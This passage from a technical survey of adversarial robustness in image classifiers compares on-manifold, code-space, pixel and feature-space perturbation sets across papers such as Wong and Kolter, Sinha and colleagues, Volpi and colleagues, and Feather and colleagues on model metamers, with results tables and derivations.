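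After training on 66 million different images, the network classified 98.75 per cent of test images correctly. Kindermans and Staats tried nine limits on the change to the code, and the most effective attack lowered accuracy only to 94.8 per cent. A pixel attack that was very hard to see lowered it to 12.86 per cent. Larger code changes did not lower accuracy further, since they often changed the true label or made the curve easier to classify. The remaining on-manifold errors tended to be on curves close to changing class, which people also find difficult. Kindermans and Staats criticise the use of separate manifolds for each class because it leaves out the boundary between classes, where a real handwritten 1 and 7 can look identical.

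In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion using learned generators that take both the code and the class label as input. The table shows their models' accuracy under each attack.

| Training | MNIST, pixel attack | MNIST, code attack | CIFAR-10, pixel attack | CIFAR-10, code attack | ImageNet, pixel attack | ImageNet, code attack |
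|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9% | 10.7% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| On pixel perturbations | 95.5% | 15.5% | 50.2% | 8.5% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| On code perturbations | 2.1% | 96.8% | 3.2% | 26.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| On both | 95.7% | 96.0% | 49.8% | 28.5% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger than pixel attacks. This holds on all three datasets for models trained on pixel perturbations, but only on CIFAR-10 for ordinary models. The comparison also depends on the limits they chose, since a code change of 0.1 and a pixel change of 8/255 have no common scale.

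Differences in test error can't explain why the two papers disagree. The ordinary MNIST model misclassifies 1.2 per cent of unaltered images, about as many as the curve classifier, yet the code attack leaves it with 10.7 per cent accuracy instead of 94.8. The papers more likely disagree because the learned generators produced images far from the originals, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, and some of these images no longer clearly belonged to their class. Nobody rechecked the labels of the generated images. The generated digits may also contain clues to the class that real digits lack, because the generator receives the correct label. The MNIST model trained on code perturbations classified 99.7 per cent of images correctly under a weaker, one-step code attack, but only 98.6 per cent of unaltered digits.

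Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no generator. They limited the L2 size of the perturbation and restricted it to the directions in which the training images of a class vary most. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 12 per cent when the attack used the 500 directions of greatest variation and 22 per cent when it used the 500 of least variation. This suggests that the model is vulnerable to common kinds of variation as well as rare ones. But combining 500 common directions can easily produce an image unlike any in the dataset, so the attack is on-manifold only in a loose sense.

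The table shows most clearly that training on one kind of perturbation gives little protection against the other. Code perturbations also look doubtful as a general way to improve accuracy. On unaltered images, training on them raised accuracy from 74.7 to 78.1 per cent on ImageNet but lowered it from 91.8 to 78.9 per cent on CIFAR-10.

### Learning a perturbation set from pairs

An ordinary autoencoder learns how images differ from each other, including changes of class. Wong and Kolter instead train a generator on pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a perturbed version of x, such as the same photograph in fog. This requires collecting or creating the pairs, but not describing the perturbation mathematically.

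Their model is a conditional variational autoencoder with three networks. The encoder takes both the original image x and x̃, and outputs a normal distribution over codes, with a mean and a spread for each number in the code. The prior network takes only x and outputs another normal distribution, with mean μ(x) and spread σ(x). The decoder g(z, x) takes x and a code z drawn from the encoder's distribution, and is trained to reproduce x̃. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the encoder's distribution differs from the prior network's.

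For a new image x, there is no x̃ to encode, so the perturbation set uses a ball around the prior network's mean:

S(x) = { g(μ(x) + u · σ(x), x) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε }

Wong and Kolter choose ε as the smallest radius that contains the mean codes of all perturbations in a validation set. They prefer a perturbation set that is too large to one that is too small, since the smaller one would leave out real perturbations.

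They define two properties that a learned set should have. The "necessary subset" property requires the set to contain an image within a small distance δ of the real perturbation x̃. This matters for adversarial training, which doesn't use anything outside the set. The "sufficient likelihood" property requires x̃ to have a high enough probability when codes come from the prior distribution truncated at radius ε. This matters when the generator supplies random training examples.

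Their first theorem links the necessary subset property to the training objective. Let E be the average squared reconstruction error for a pair, and let the KL divergence of the i-th number in the code be at most Kᵢ/2. Let r be the radius of a ball that contains a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution. Then some code satisfies both

‖u‖ ≤ B · r + √(ΣKᵢ) and ‖g(z, x) − x̃‖² ≤ E/(1 − α)

where B limits how much wider the encoder's distribution can be than the prior's. The proof has three steps:

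1. Take the ball that contains a share 1 − α of the encoder's distribution. If every code in it had an error above E/(1 − α), these codes alone would push the average above E. At least one code must therefore do better. With α = 0.5, its error is at most twice the average.
2. A small KL divergence means that the encoder's mean is close to the prior's and that its spread is not much larger.
3. The distance from the prior's mean to the good code is at most the distance between the two means plus the distance from the encoder's mean to the code. Adding them gives the limit on ‖u‖.

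Better training lowers both E and the Kᵢ, so the set comes closer to real perturbations without a larger radius. A second theorem bounds the average error over codes drawn from the prior, and so supports the sufficient likelihood property. The bound is E/(1 − α) multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the Kᵢ and r, so it gives little indication of the size of the error in practice.

Neither theorem limits how far the set's most extreme image is from a real perturbation. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a function that is zero except for a narrow spike. As the spike gets taller and narrower, its maximum grows without limit while its average approaches zero. Random samples would rarely hit such a spike, but an adversarial search might find it. They therefore measured all three quantities, as mean squared pixel differences from the real perturbation:

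| Perturbation | Closest image found | Average image | Farthest image found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating, resizing and moving MNIST digits | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Lighting of indoor and other real scenes | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

A large distance in the last column is not necessarily a flaw, because a digit rotated to the left differs a lot from the same digit rotated to the right.

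### Robustness to corruptions and lighting

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter used 12 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, all at the highest severity. They compared several ways of training a classifier. The two worst-case columns give accuracy when an attacker searches the generator's codes within a radius of 3.9 or 10.2. These radii are the median and the 75th percentile for real corruptions.

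| Training | Unaltered images | The 12 corruptions | Three new corruptions | Worst case, 3.9 | Worst case, 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On pixel perturbations (L-infinity) | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random generated images | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
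| On worst-case generated images | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The worst-case columns favour the last two methods, which trained on the generator that the attack uses. Results on the three new corruptions are better evidence, because those images did not come from the generator. On these corruptions, training on generated images still beat training directly on corrupted images by nearly 5 percentage points. But training on random samples did almost as well as training on worst-case ones, so the adversarial search mainly helped against adversarial attacks.

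Distance between codes also separated the corruptions by type. A radius of 5 covered all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but left out the snow, frost, fog and glass blur, even though all had the same severity level. Reducing the radius therefore excludes whole types of corruption instead of making all of them milder.

Wong and Kolter also certified models through randomised smoothing. They add normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to the code, generate 10,000 images and classify each one. If the majority label's share is at least p, no code change smaller than s · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter that label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if s = 1.22 and p = 0.84, no change smaller than about 1.2 can alter it. Because the share is estimated from a sample, Wong and Kolter allow a 0.1 per cent chance that a certificate is wrong.

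With s = 1.22, the smoothed model was 94.0 per cent accurate on unaltered images. Its certified accuracy was 66.1 per cent at a radius of 2.7 and 15.3 per cent at 3.9. Raising s to 3.19 increased certified accuracy at a radius of 3.9 to 39.4 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 86.7 per cent. No image received a certificate at a radius of 10.2.

The lighting experiment used about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The model had to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. Training on the real photographs gave the best ordinary accuracy, 45.2 per cent, compared with 41.7 per cent for adversarial training on generated lighting. Under the worst lighting within the full radius of 17, adversarial training did better, with 35.4 per cent compared with 27.1 per cent for training on the real photographs. At that radius, dark shadows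 began to hide the objects in some generated images, so the set probably included changes that no model should have to withstand. The certified model reached 12.4 per cent at a radius of 7.35, the median for real lighting changes.

### What the decoder cannot produce

A guarantee over generated images does not cover images the generator cannot produce. Wong and Kolter trained generators on MNIST digits with random L-infinity noise of up to 0.3. The better of the two reached an error of 0.25 for the closest image in its set, hardly less than the 0.32 for an average one. The set therefore contained almost none of the noise patterns, which share too little structure for a generator to learn. Xiao and colleagues' MNIST results show how much this gap can matter, since the model with 96.8 per cent accuracy under a code attack had 2.1 per cent under a pixel attack.

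The gap exists even for perturbations that the generator has learned well. A smooth decoder that maps k numbers to an image can produce at most a k-dimensional surface, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. *Latent Geometric Chords* raises the limit to 2k by using differences between decoded images, but 2k is still small when k is small. A real foggy photograph will almost never lie exactly on such a surface. If the nearest generated image differs from the photograph by β in pixel distance, the guarantee covers it only if the model is also known to be stable under that pixel change. Code-based guarantees therefore still need some robustness in a pixel norm.

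Formal verification does not close this gap either. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) joins a learned generator to a classifier and tries to prove that the classifier correctly labels the image generated from every code within a given radius. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark of this kind for sheared MNIST digits. Such a proof avoids the sampling error of randomised smoothing, but it covers the same generated images.

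A better generator can cover more of the realistic images. Diffusion models, which turn noise into images through repeated denoising, are a natural choice. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Shen, Hsieh and He, 2026) proves that, if the data manifold is smooth enough, these models can learn its shape from fewer examples than they would need to learn exactly how common each image is. The theorem concerns coverage of the manifold, so it doesn't establish robustness to pixel noise that moves an image off the manifold.

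Much recent work uses diffusion models for attacks. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes the basic method, introduced by DiffAttack. The attacker runs the denoising process backwards to find a code for the image, then changes this code to raise the classifier's loss. According to *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such attacks on people, DiffAttack uses the model's attention maps to preserve the image's structure and sets no conventional norm limit. A realistic result may therefore still differ visibly from the original, a risk that *TRAIL* (2025) attributes to the many denoising steps. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) avoids full diffusion sampling by searching the codes of a pretrained decoder. This search favours smooth changes over pixel noise.

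*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies randomised smoothing to a generator's codes as a defence, so its certificates have the same limit as Wong and Kolter's. Other defences use a generative model as a filter that moves each input back to the learned manifold before classification. Kindermans and Staats note that attackers have defeated these filters. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning an accurate manifold, since their own experiments support the idea behind the filter.

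## How can distance be measured in the features of a classifier?

Any layer of an image classifier can serve as a feature map. The later layers tend to keep mainly the information that separates the classes, so recolouring a digit changes many of its pixels but ideally hardly changes these features.

### A budget for moving the training data

The method behind this approach began with distances between whole datasets. Ordinary adversarial training gives every example the same limit ε. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, instead set one limit ρ for all the data. A transport cost c(z, z₀) measures the change from an example z₀ to z, and the distance W(P, P₀) between two distributions is the lowest average transport cost of turning one into the other. Training aims to minimise the average loss on the worst distribution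 P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ. Because ρ limits only the average transport cost, the adversary may move a few examples a long way and leave the others alone.

Nobody can search all possible distributions, but a duality theorem replaces this search with a separate one for each example:

worst average loss within ρ = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + average of φ(z₀) }

φ(z₀) = max over z of { loss(z) − γ · c(z, z₀) }

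Here γ is the penalty per unit of transport cost. Sinha and colleagues choose a value of γ instead of a budget and train on φ. At each step they move a training example by gradient ascent to raise the loss minus γ times the transport cost, then adjust the weights to lower the loss at the resulting point. If the cost is half the squared distance and γ is large, an example moves by roughly the gradient of its loss divided by γ. An example whose gradient is twice as large as another's therefore moves about twice as far, whereas a search within a ball tends to push both to the edge.

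A large penalty γ also makes the search reliable. If γ is greater than the fastest rate at which the loss gradient changes, the penalised loss has a single peak and gradient ascent will find it. This requires a smooth network. For networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues also derive a certificate that the worst average loss on new data is at most γρ plus the average of φ on the training data, plus an error term that shrinks as the dataset grows. This certificate bounds an average, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular image will keep its label.

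On MNIST, with a squared L2 cost on pixels, the single-peak condition held for 98 per cent of the training examples. The model classified at least 99 per cent of unaltered digits correctly. Against imperceptible attacks, it matched or beat models trained by other adversarial methods, but it did worse against large attacks. Defending against large attacks requires a low γ, for which the guarantee of a single peak no longer holds.

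A low γ can also make two examples move past each other when swapping their destinations would have required less total movement. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that an optimal adversary never does this. Standard adversarial training, which moves each example separately by local search, does it unless the adversary is severely restricted.

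The theory places few restrictions on the cost. Sinha and colleagues suggest an infinite cost for changing an example's label, or for changing pixels outside a chosen region. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) assigns a finite cost to label changes, so its adversary can alter labels as well as inputs.

### Replacing the pixel cost with a feature cost

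Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, use this freedom to prepare a model for domains it has never seen, such as photographed house numbers when all its training digits are handwritten. With h(x) for the output of the last hidden layer, their cost is:

c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ½ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² if y = y′, and ∞ otherwise

The infinite cost applies to the label stored with an image, so every altered image keeps its original label, even if the picture no longer shows the same thing. Only the feature distance makes the search less likely to turn a 3 into an 8.

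The algorithm repeats three steps for a chosen number of rounds:

1. Train the network on the current dataset, for 100 steps in the digit experiment.
2. Draw as many examples as the original dataset holds, and change the pixels of each by 15 steps of gradient ascent on the loss minus γ times the cost.
3. Add the altered images to the dataset with their labels.

The method needs no decoder, because the gradient of the feature distance passes back through the network to the pixels. Later rounds can also sample images that earlier rounds altered, so changes can accumulate. A final round of training uses the enlarged dataset.

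Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other digit datasets. With γ = 1, the accuracies were:

| Test digits | Ordinary training | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.3% | 28.4% | 33.5% |
| Digits on photographic backgrounds (MNIST-M) | 54.8% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| Computer-generated digits (SYN) | 40.6% | 41.8% | 44.1% |
| Scanned postal digits (USPS) | 78.9% | 77.8% | 76.8% |

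The method improved performance on the three datasets that differ most from MNIST but slightly reduced it on USPS, which closely resembles MNIST. Volpi and colleagues suspect a trade-off between performance on distant and nearby domains.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the feature distance. In a direct comparison with γ = 10,000 and one round, the feature distance did better than a pixel distance. But the two distances have no common scale, so the same γ may have restricted one search much more than the other. Changing γ also made little difference. Between γ = 0.000001 and γ = 10,000, accuracy on SVHN after four rounds stayed between 30.4 and 34.6 per cent, with no clear trend. At the low end distance is barely penalised, so the limit of 15 steps must be what keeps the images near the originals. Much of the improvement may therefore come from adding hard examples to the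 dataset, whatever distance the search uses.

The second experiment used computer-generated street scenes, in which the network had to label every pixel. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. Volpi and colleagues trained each network on 900 images of one place in one condition, such as fog or night, and tested it in two other places under five conditions. For networks trained on a highway, one round of the method raised the score in all 50 combinations of training and test conditions. For the network trained on the highway at night, the average rose from 13.1 to 21.8. However, for a network trained on a New York-like city in spring, the score fell in nine of ten tests, and the average dropped from 20.2 to 17.9.

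Later methods have improved on these results. On the four digit datasets, *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) lists an average accuracy of 54.6 per cent for Volpi and colleagues' method and 59.3 per cent for a successor called ME-ADA. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) says that such methods can be highly effective but can't cover styles far from the training domain.

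### A distance that changes during training

Distance is measured in the last hidden layer of the network being trained, so every weight update changes the distances between images. Volpi and colleagues call their distance adaptive. If the network learns to ignore colour, recolouring an image moves it a shorter distance, and the next search can change colours more. But images that are close in one round may be far apart in the next.

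The scale of the features isn't fixed either. Suppose we multiply every feature in the last hidden layer by 10 and divide the weights applied to them by 10. The network's outputs stay the same, but all feature distances are 10 times as large and squared distances are 100 times as large. We therefore can't use a feature radius or a value of γ to compare two networks unless we put their features on a common scale.

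This could be a problem if training minimised φ exactly. Because the cost depends on the weights, the gradient of φ contains a term for the cost as well as one for the loss. Following the cost term would push the features of the original and altered images apart, for instance by rescaling them. Volpi and colleagues' update uses only the gradient of the loss at the altered image. In effect, it holds the distance fixed during each weight update, which avoids this problem but no longer follows the exact gradient of the stated objective.

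Their theory also suggests a limit on what this training can achieve. If some image exists for every possible list of features, the search over images becomes a search over features. For large γ, φ is then roughly the ordinary loss plus a penalty proportional to

‖w_y − Σ p_j w_j‖² / γ

where w_j holds the final layer's weights for class j, p_j is the predicted probability of that class, and y is the correct class. Nothing in this penalty depends on how fast the features respond to pixels. A network could make it small and still let a tiny pixel change move the features a long way. The assumption about features is also unrealistic for a ReLU layer, which cannot output negative numbers.

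Measuring distance in a fixed, pretrained network avoids the moving target, since its weights stay the same while the classifier trains.

### The same attacks measured in both spaces

*Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) uses the first layers of VGG-19 as a fixed feature map. Each channel of a layer holds one filter's responses across the image. The paper treats the mean and standard deviation of these responses as the image's style and the remaining pattern as its content. The attack multiplies or divides the means and standard deviations by up to 1.5 to find a combination that fools the target classifier. A decoder, trained on pairs of images from the same class, converts the altered features into a picture. The resulting pictures differ from the originals in ways such as colour and the sharpness of outlines.

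They measured this style attack and an ordinary pixel attack in both spaces, using classifiers already trained to resist pixel attacks. They also measured what the decoder does to an image whose style is unaltered.

| Images | Change | Largest pixel change | Pixel L2 | Feature L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel attack | 0.03 | 1.51 | 41.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Decoder alone | 0.19 | 1.85 | 25.1 |
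| CIFAR-10 | Style attack | 0.27 | 4.08 | 43.4 |
| ImageNet | Pixel attack | 0.03 | 9.24 | 227 |
| ImageNet | Decoder alone | 0.88 | 44.67 | 214 |
| ImageNet | Style attack | 0.86 | 54.89 | 236 |

On CIFAR-10, the style attack moved images 2.7 times as far as the pixel attack did, measured by pixel L2 distance, but only 4 per cent further in feature space. The gap in pixel distance was larger on ImageNet, although the decoder alone caused most of that gap.

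The feature distances are modest partly because Xu and colleagues rescaled every channel to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before computing them. This removes the two quantities that the attack changes, so the distance mostly captures side effects on the content. A distance that included style would have been larger. People did find the altered images fairly natural. When they saw a pair of images for three seconds and were asked to pick the realistic one, they chose the altered image 41.9 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean they could not tell. This test measured realism, so it does not show whether the feature distance matches perceived similarity.

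### Converting between feature and input distances

The conversion used for an encoder's codes works for any feature map. If features change at most K times as fast as inputs, a feature change of size r needs an input change of at least r/K. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) applies this to concept bottleneck models, which score an image on named attributes, such as "has curved beak", and then choose a class from the scores.

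Sridhar assumes that K is finite but doesn't measure it, so the result gives no pixel distance. The result also applies only to feature changes that some image can cause. Sridhar's bird classifier uses 312 scores between 0 and 1, so no two lists of scores can be more than √312 (about 17.7) apart. Sridhar reports that the defence raises the score change an attacker needs from 0.46 to over 4,200, but no image could produce a change that large.

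Xu and colleagues' measurements show how loose the limit can be. Their pixel attack on CIFAR-10 moved the features by 41.7 with a pixel change of 1.51, so K is at least 27.6 for their feature map. If K were 27.6, the style attack's feature change of 43.4 would guarantee a pixel change of at least 1.6, but the actual pixel change was 4.08. A higher K would make the guarantee weaker.

Nothing follows in the other direction without a matching lower bound. To conclude that a small feature change means a small input change, we need a positive number m such that, for the feature map φ,

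‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≥ m · ‖x − x′‖

A feature change of at most r then implies an input change of at most r/m. Take an input of two numbers, a and b, with features 10a and 0.1b. The features change by at most K = 10 times and at least m = 0.1 times as much as the input, so a feature change of 1 can come from an input change as small as 0.1 or as large as 10. A larger feature change can also come from a smaller input change, since changing a by 0.2 changes the features by 2, while changing b by 10 changes them by only 1. If the second feature were 0 · b, m would be zero and b could change without limit while the features stayed the same. m is also zero for any continuous layer that has fewer numbers than the image has pixel values, because some different images must share the same features.

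With a single linear feature, perturbation sets defined in input space and feature space can match exactly. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that compresses data into a few weighted sums. If each input number may change by up to δ, one weighted sum can change by any amount up to δ times the sum of the absolute weights. With several features, the sets may no longer match, because the same input change affects all the features. For example, if inputs a and b may each change by up to δ, then a + b and a − b can each change by 2δ, but not both at once. A perturbation set that limits each feature separately would include combinations that no allowed input change can produce.

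### Does the choice of features matter more than the norm?

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, argue that it does. They describe both the classifier and the oracle that supplies the true labels as a feature map followed by a simple decision rule. In their framework, a classifier is robust if inputs that are close in the oracle's features are always close in its own. Two results follow:

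- If the classifier uses even one feature that the oracle doesn't need, it isn't robust, however accurate it is. An adversary can change that feature while the oracle sees no difference.
- If the classifier and the oracle use the same features, the classifier is robust even when they measure distance with different norms.

The first result holds only if the classifier's decision depends on the extra feature, since a feature with zero weight is harmless. The second holds because all norms on a fixed number of features are within a constant factor of each other. For n numbers, the L2 distance is at least the L-infinity distance and at most √n times as large. Inputs that are close enough in one norm are therefore close in the other, but √n is about 55 for the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image. By the theorem, some safe radius exists in either norm, but a model robust at a given radius in one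 norm may not be robust at the same radius in the other, so the choice of norm can still matter a great deal in practice.

Xu and colleagues' experiments support the emphasis on features. A CIFAR-10 model trained with Mądry and colleagues' method classified 77.8 per cent of unaltered images correctly, 41.4 per cent under a pixel attack and 7.1 per cent under the style attack. In a preliminary study, Xu and colleagues also trained models on the style attack itself:

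| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Success of style attack | Success of recolouring attack | Success of pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 100% | 62.2% | 99.6% |
| On pixel attacks | 78.1% | 94.0% | 65.1% | 44.2% |
| On style attacks | 82.4% | 73.3% | 48.3% | 92.7% |

Training on style attacks gave some protection against them and against a separate attack that shifts an image's colours, but little against pixel attacks, even though the style and pixel attacks both use an L-infinity limit. This limit applies to the logarithms of the style factors in the style attack and to pixel values in the pixel attack. Style training also protected less against style attacks than pixel training does against pixel attacks, though a deeper network lowered the style attack's success rate to 66.4 per cent.

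## When does a distance between features mislead?

A feature distance should be small for changes that leave the correct answer alone and large for changes that alter it. It can fail in three ways:

- Equal distances can correspond to very unequal changes in the image. The perturbation set is then too large for some examples and too small for others.
- Very different images can have nearly the same features. A robustness guarantee then demands the wrong thing, because the perturbation set contains images to which the original answer doesn't apply.
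- Nearly identical images can have very different features. The guarantee is then too weak, because changes that nobody can see fall outside the perturbation set.

### Equal steps in the code, unequal changes in the image

Training rewards an autoencoder for accurate reconstructions, and many different codes can produce the same ones. Suppose a decoder turns a code z between 0 and 1 into the output G(z) = 10z. Now relabel every code as u = z² and change the decoder to 10√u. The new autoencoder gives exactly the same output for every input, so no measure of reconstruction quality can tell the two apart. With the old code, a step of 0.1 always changes the output by 1. With the new one, the change depends on where the step starts:

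| Step in u | Same step in z | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.33 | 2.32 |
| 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.54 |

Suppose also that the correct class changes where the output passes 3. A radius of ε = 0.1 is then too large for an example at u = 0.01 and too small for one at u = 0.81. The first example has an output of 1, but its perturbation set includes outputs up to 3.32, so robustness requires the model to keep the same answer even where the correct class has changed. The second has an output of 9, and its set covers only outputs from 8.43 to 9.54. This excludes a drop to 7, which would not change the correct class.

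A new radius can compensate for multiplying every feature by 10, but no single radius can compensate for the relabelling.

Variational autoencoders restrict the choice of codes by pushing them, as a group, towards a standard normal distribution, but this doesn't determine the distances between them. If each code is a pair of numbers, we could rotate each one about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. The codes would keep exactly the same normal distribution, but two neighbours at slightly different distances from the origin could end up on opposite sides of it.

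Frenzel, Teleaga and Ushio explain in *Latent Space Cartography* (2019) that matching codes to a normal distribution can distort distances. Matching discourages holes in the code space, so training squeezes the gaps that exist in real data, such as those between two kinds of digit. A narrow strip of codes at a class boundary may then correspond to a wide empty region between images. Codes also crowd together near the origin, so a step of a given length covers a greater variety of images there than at the edge. Squeezed gaps are a particular problem for robustness because a small ball of codes can reach across them. They may explain why code changes of at most 0.1 sometimes crossed into another class when Stutz and colleagues trained one VAE-GAN on all classes together.

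### Measuring a code step by its effect on the image

The remedy proposed by Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, is to measure each small code step by how much it changes the decoder's output. The decoder's Jacobian J is a table of slopes, with a row for each pixel and a column for each code number. Each entry gives the rate at which that pixel changes with that code number. A small step Δz changes the image by about J Δz, and the squared size of this change is

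‖J Δz‖² = Δzᵀ (JᵀJ) Δz

The length of a path through the code space is the sum of the sizes of the many small steps along it. The corrected distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path between them.

In the example, the slope of 10√u is 5/√u, which is 50 at u = 0.01 and about 5.6 at u = 0.81. Adding up small steps gives 2.32 for the path from 0.01 to 0.11 and 0.54 for the path from 0.81 to 0.91, which equal the changes in output. With the original code z, the slope is 10 everywhere and the method gives the same two distances, so relabelling no longer makes a difference. The steps have to be small, because applying the starting slope of 50 to the whole step from 0.01 to 0.11 would give 5 instead of 2.32.

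The decoder of a variational autoencoder can output a standard deviation for each pixel as well as a mean. Arvanitidis and colleagues show that the average of JᵀJ is the sum of two terms, one for the mean and one for the standard deviation. The second term lengthens paths through regions where the standard deviation increases, so the shortest paths tend to stay close to the data. This works only if the standard deviation is large where there is no training data. Ordinary networks gave arbitrary standard deviations there, and public implementations commonly fixed the value at 1 everywhere. Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore used a different kind of network, whose standard deviation grows with distance from the training codes.

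They tested the corrected distance by grouping handwritten digits into clusters. Each test used three kinds of digit, with 1,000 images of each, and scored how well the clusters matched the digits:

| Digits | Ordinary code distance | Corrected distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 77.6% | 94.3% |
| 3, 4, 7 | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| 5, 6, 9 | 64.9% | 81.1% |

The corrected distance was clearly better at separating different digits, which a perturbation set also has to do. But the test involved no perturbations, and it doesn't show how much of the gain came from evening out the scale. Some of the gain may have come from the uncertainty term, which increases distances across the gaps between clusters.

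The correction measures changes in the image by L2 distance on pixels, so it also brings back an input-space metric. A path between two images cannot be shorter than the straight line between them, so all decoded images within a corrected distance r of dec(z) lie inside the pixel ball of radius r around dec(z). This set leaves out most of that ball, including the random noise, but like the ball, it can include harmless changes that alter many pixels only if r is large. In the four-pixel example, the shifted stripe would still be at least 2 away from the original.

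Frenzel and colleagues seriously question whether L2 distance captures what matters in images. As an alternative, they discuss measuring the change in a hidden layer of the decoder instead of its output. This replaces the pixel norm with another feature distance, whose scale may also be uneven. They also suggest training a classifier on the codes and measuring how fast its predicted probabilities change, which makes distances long at class boundaries and short elsewhere. This distance resembles the one that Tramèr and colleagues derived from a perfect classifier, but it is only as good as the trained classifier.

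### Are the learned surfaces curved at all?

Finding shortest paths takes a lot of computation and may often be unnecessary. In *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017) trained variational autoencoders with codes of 32 numbers on photographs of faces and house numbers. The surfaces formed by the decoded images were nearly flat, and straight lines between codes came close to the shortest paths.

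A surface can be flat in this sense and still bend through space. Shao and colleagues compare such a surface to a sheet of paper rolled into a spiral. Rolling the sheet doesn't change the length of a line drawn on it. Their result therefore allows the decoder to be strongly nonlinear.

A flat surface can still have an uneven scale. The decoder 10√u traces out a one-dimensional curve, which has no intrinsic curvature. The straight line between two values of u is the shortest path because it is the only one. Yet a step of 0.1 in u changes the output more than four times as much near one end as near the other. On a flat surface we can skip the search for the shortest path, but we still need the decoder's Jacobian, J, to calculate the path's length.

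The two papers also measured different things. Shao and colleagues used only the decoder's mean output, without the uncertainty term that pushes shortest paths away from empty regions. The face images they used may also vary more gradually than digits, which fall into separate classes. Shao and colleagues themselves call for tests on other architectures and datasets, so near-flatness needs to be checked for each model.

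### Different images with the same features

When a feature map gives two images the same features, the distance between them in feature space is zero, and rescaling cannot change that. Every classifier discards some information, so the test of its features is whether people would discard the same information.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran this test on image and sound models in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural input does.

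To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded a network's activations at a chosen stage for a natural image or sound. They then started from white noise and changed it by gradient descent until its activations at that stage matched the recorded ones. The match had to be far closer than that between random pairs of natural inputs, and the network had to assign the metamer to the same class as the original. In a network that passes information only forwards, matching one stage also matches all later ones.

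People then tried to recognise the metamers. They sorted images into 16 categories and, for sounds, picked the word in the middle of a two-second clip from a list of 793. Feather and colleagues tested recognition rather than whether people could tell a metamer from the original, because a person can notice differences that have nothing to do with the task. If the network discards only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should still be able to recognise its metamers as dogs or chairs.

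People could usually recognize metamers from early stages. But in all ten standard image networks, human recognition fell at later stages and came close to chance at the last ones, even though the networks classified the metamers as accurately as natural images. Most late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern. The two speech networks gave similar results, with late-stage metamers that sounded like noise.

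Several obvious explanations did not account for how hard the metamers were to recognise. Networks trained without class labels, by learning to give similar features to different crops of the same photograph, had final-stage metamers that were just as hard to recognise. So did networks trained to rely less on texture. Adding a preference for smooth images to the search made one network's metamers easier to recognise, but they remained much harder to recognise than natural images.

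Even the smallest possible feature ball around a photograph of a dog can contain images that nobody would call a dog. This affects code-distance sets more than decoded sets, which contain only what the decoder can produce. A short search that starts from the photograph, like Volpi and colleagues', may also never reach such images.

Classifying noise as a dog isn't strictly an invariance failure, because noise belongs to no class. Requiring a model to do so is still a mistake, because the model should be allowed to reject such an input or give it an uncertain prediction.

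### What adversarial training does to metamers

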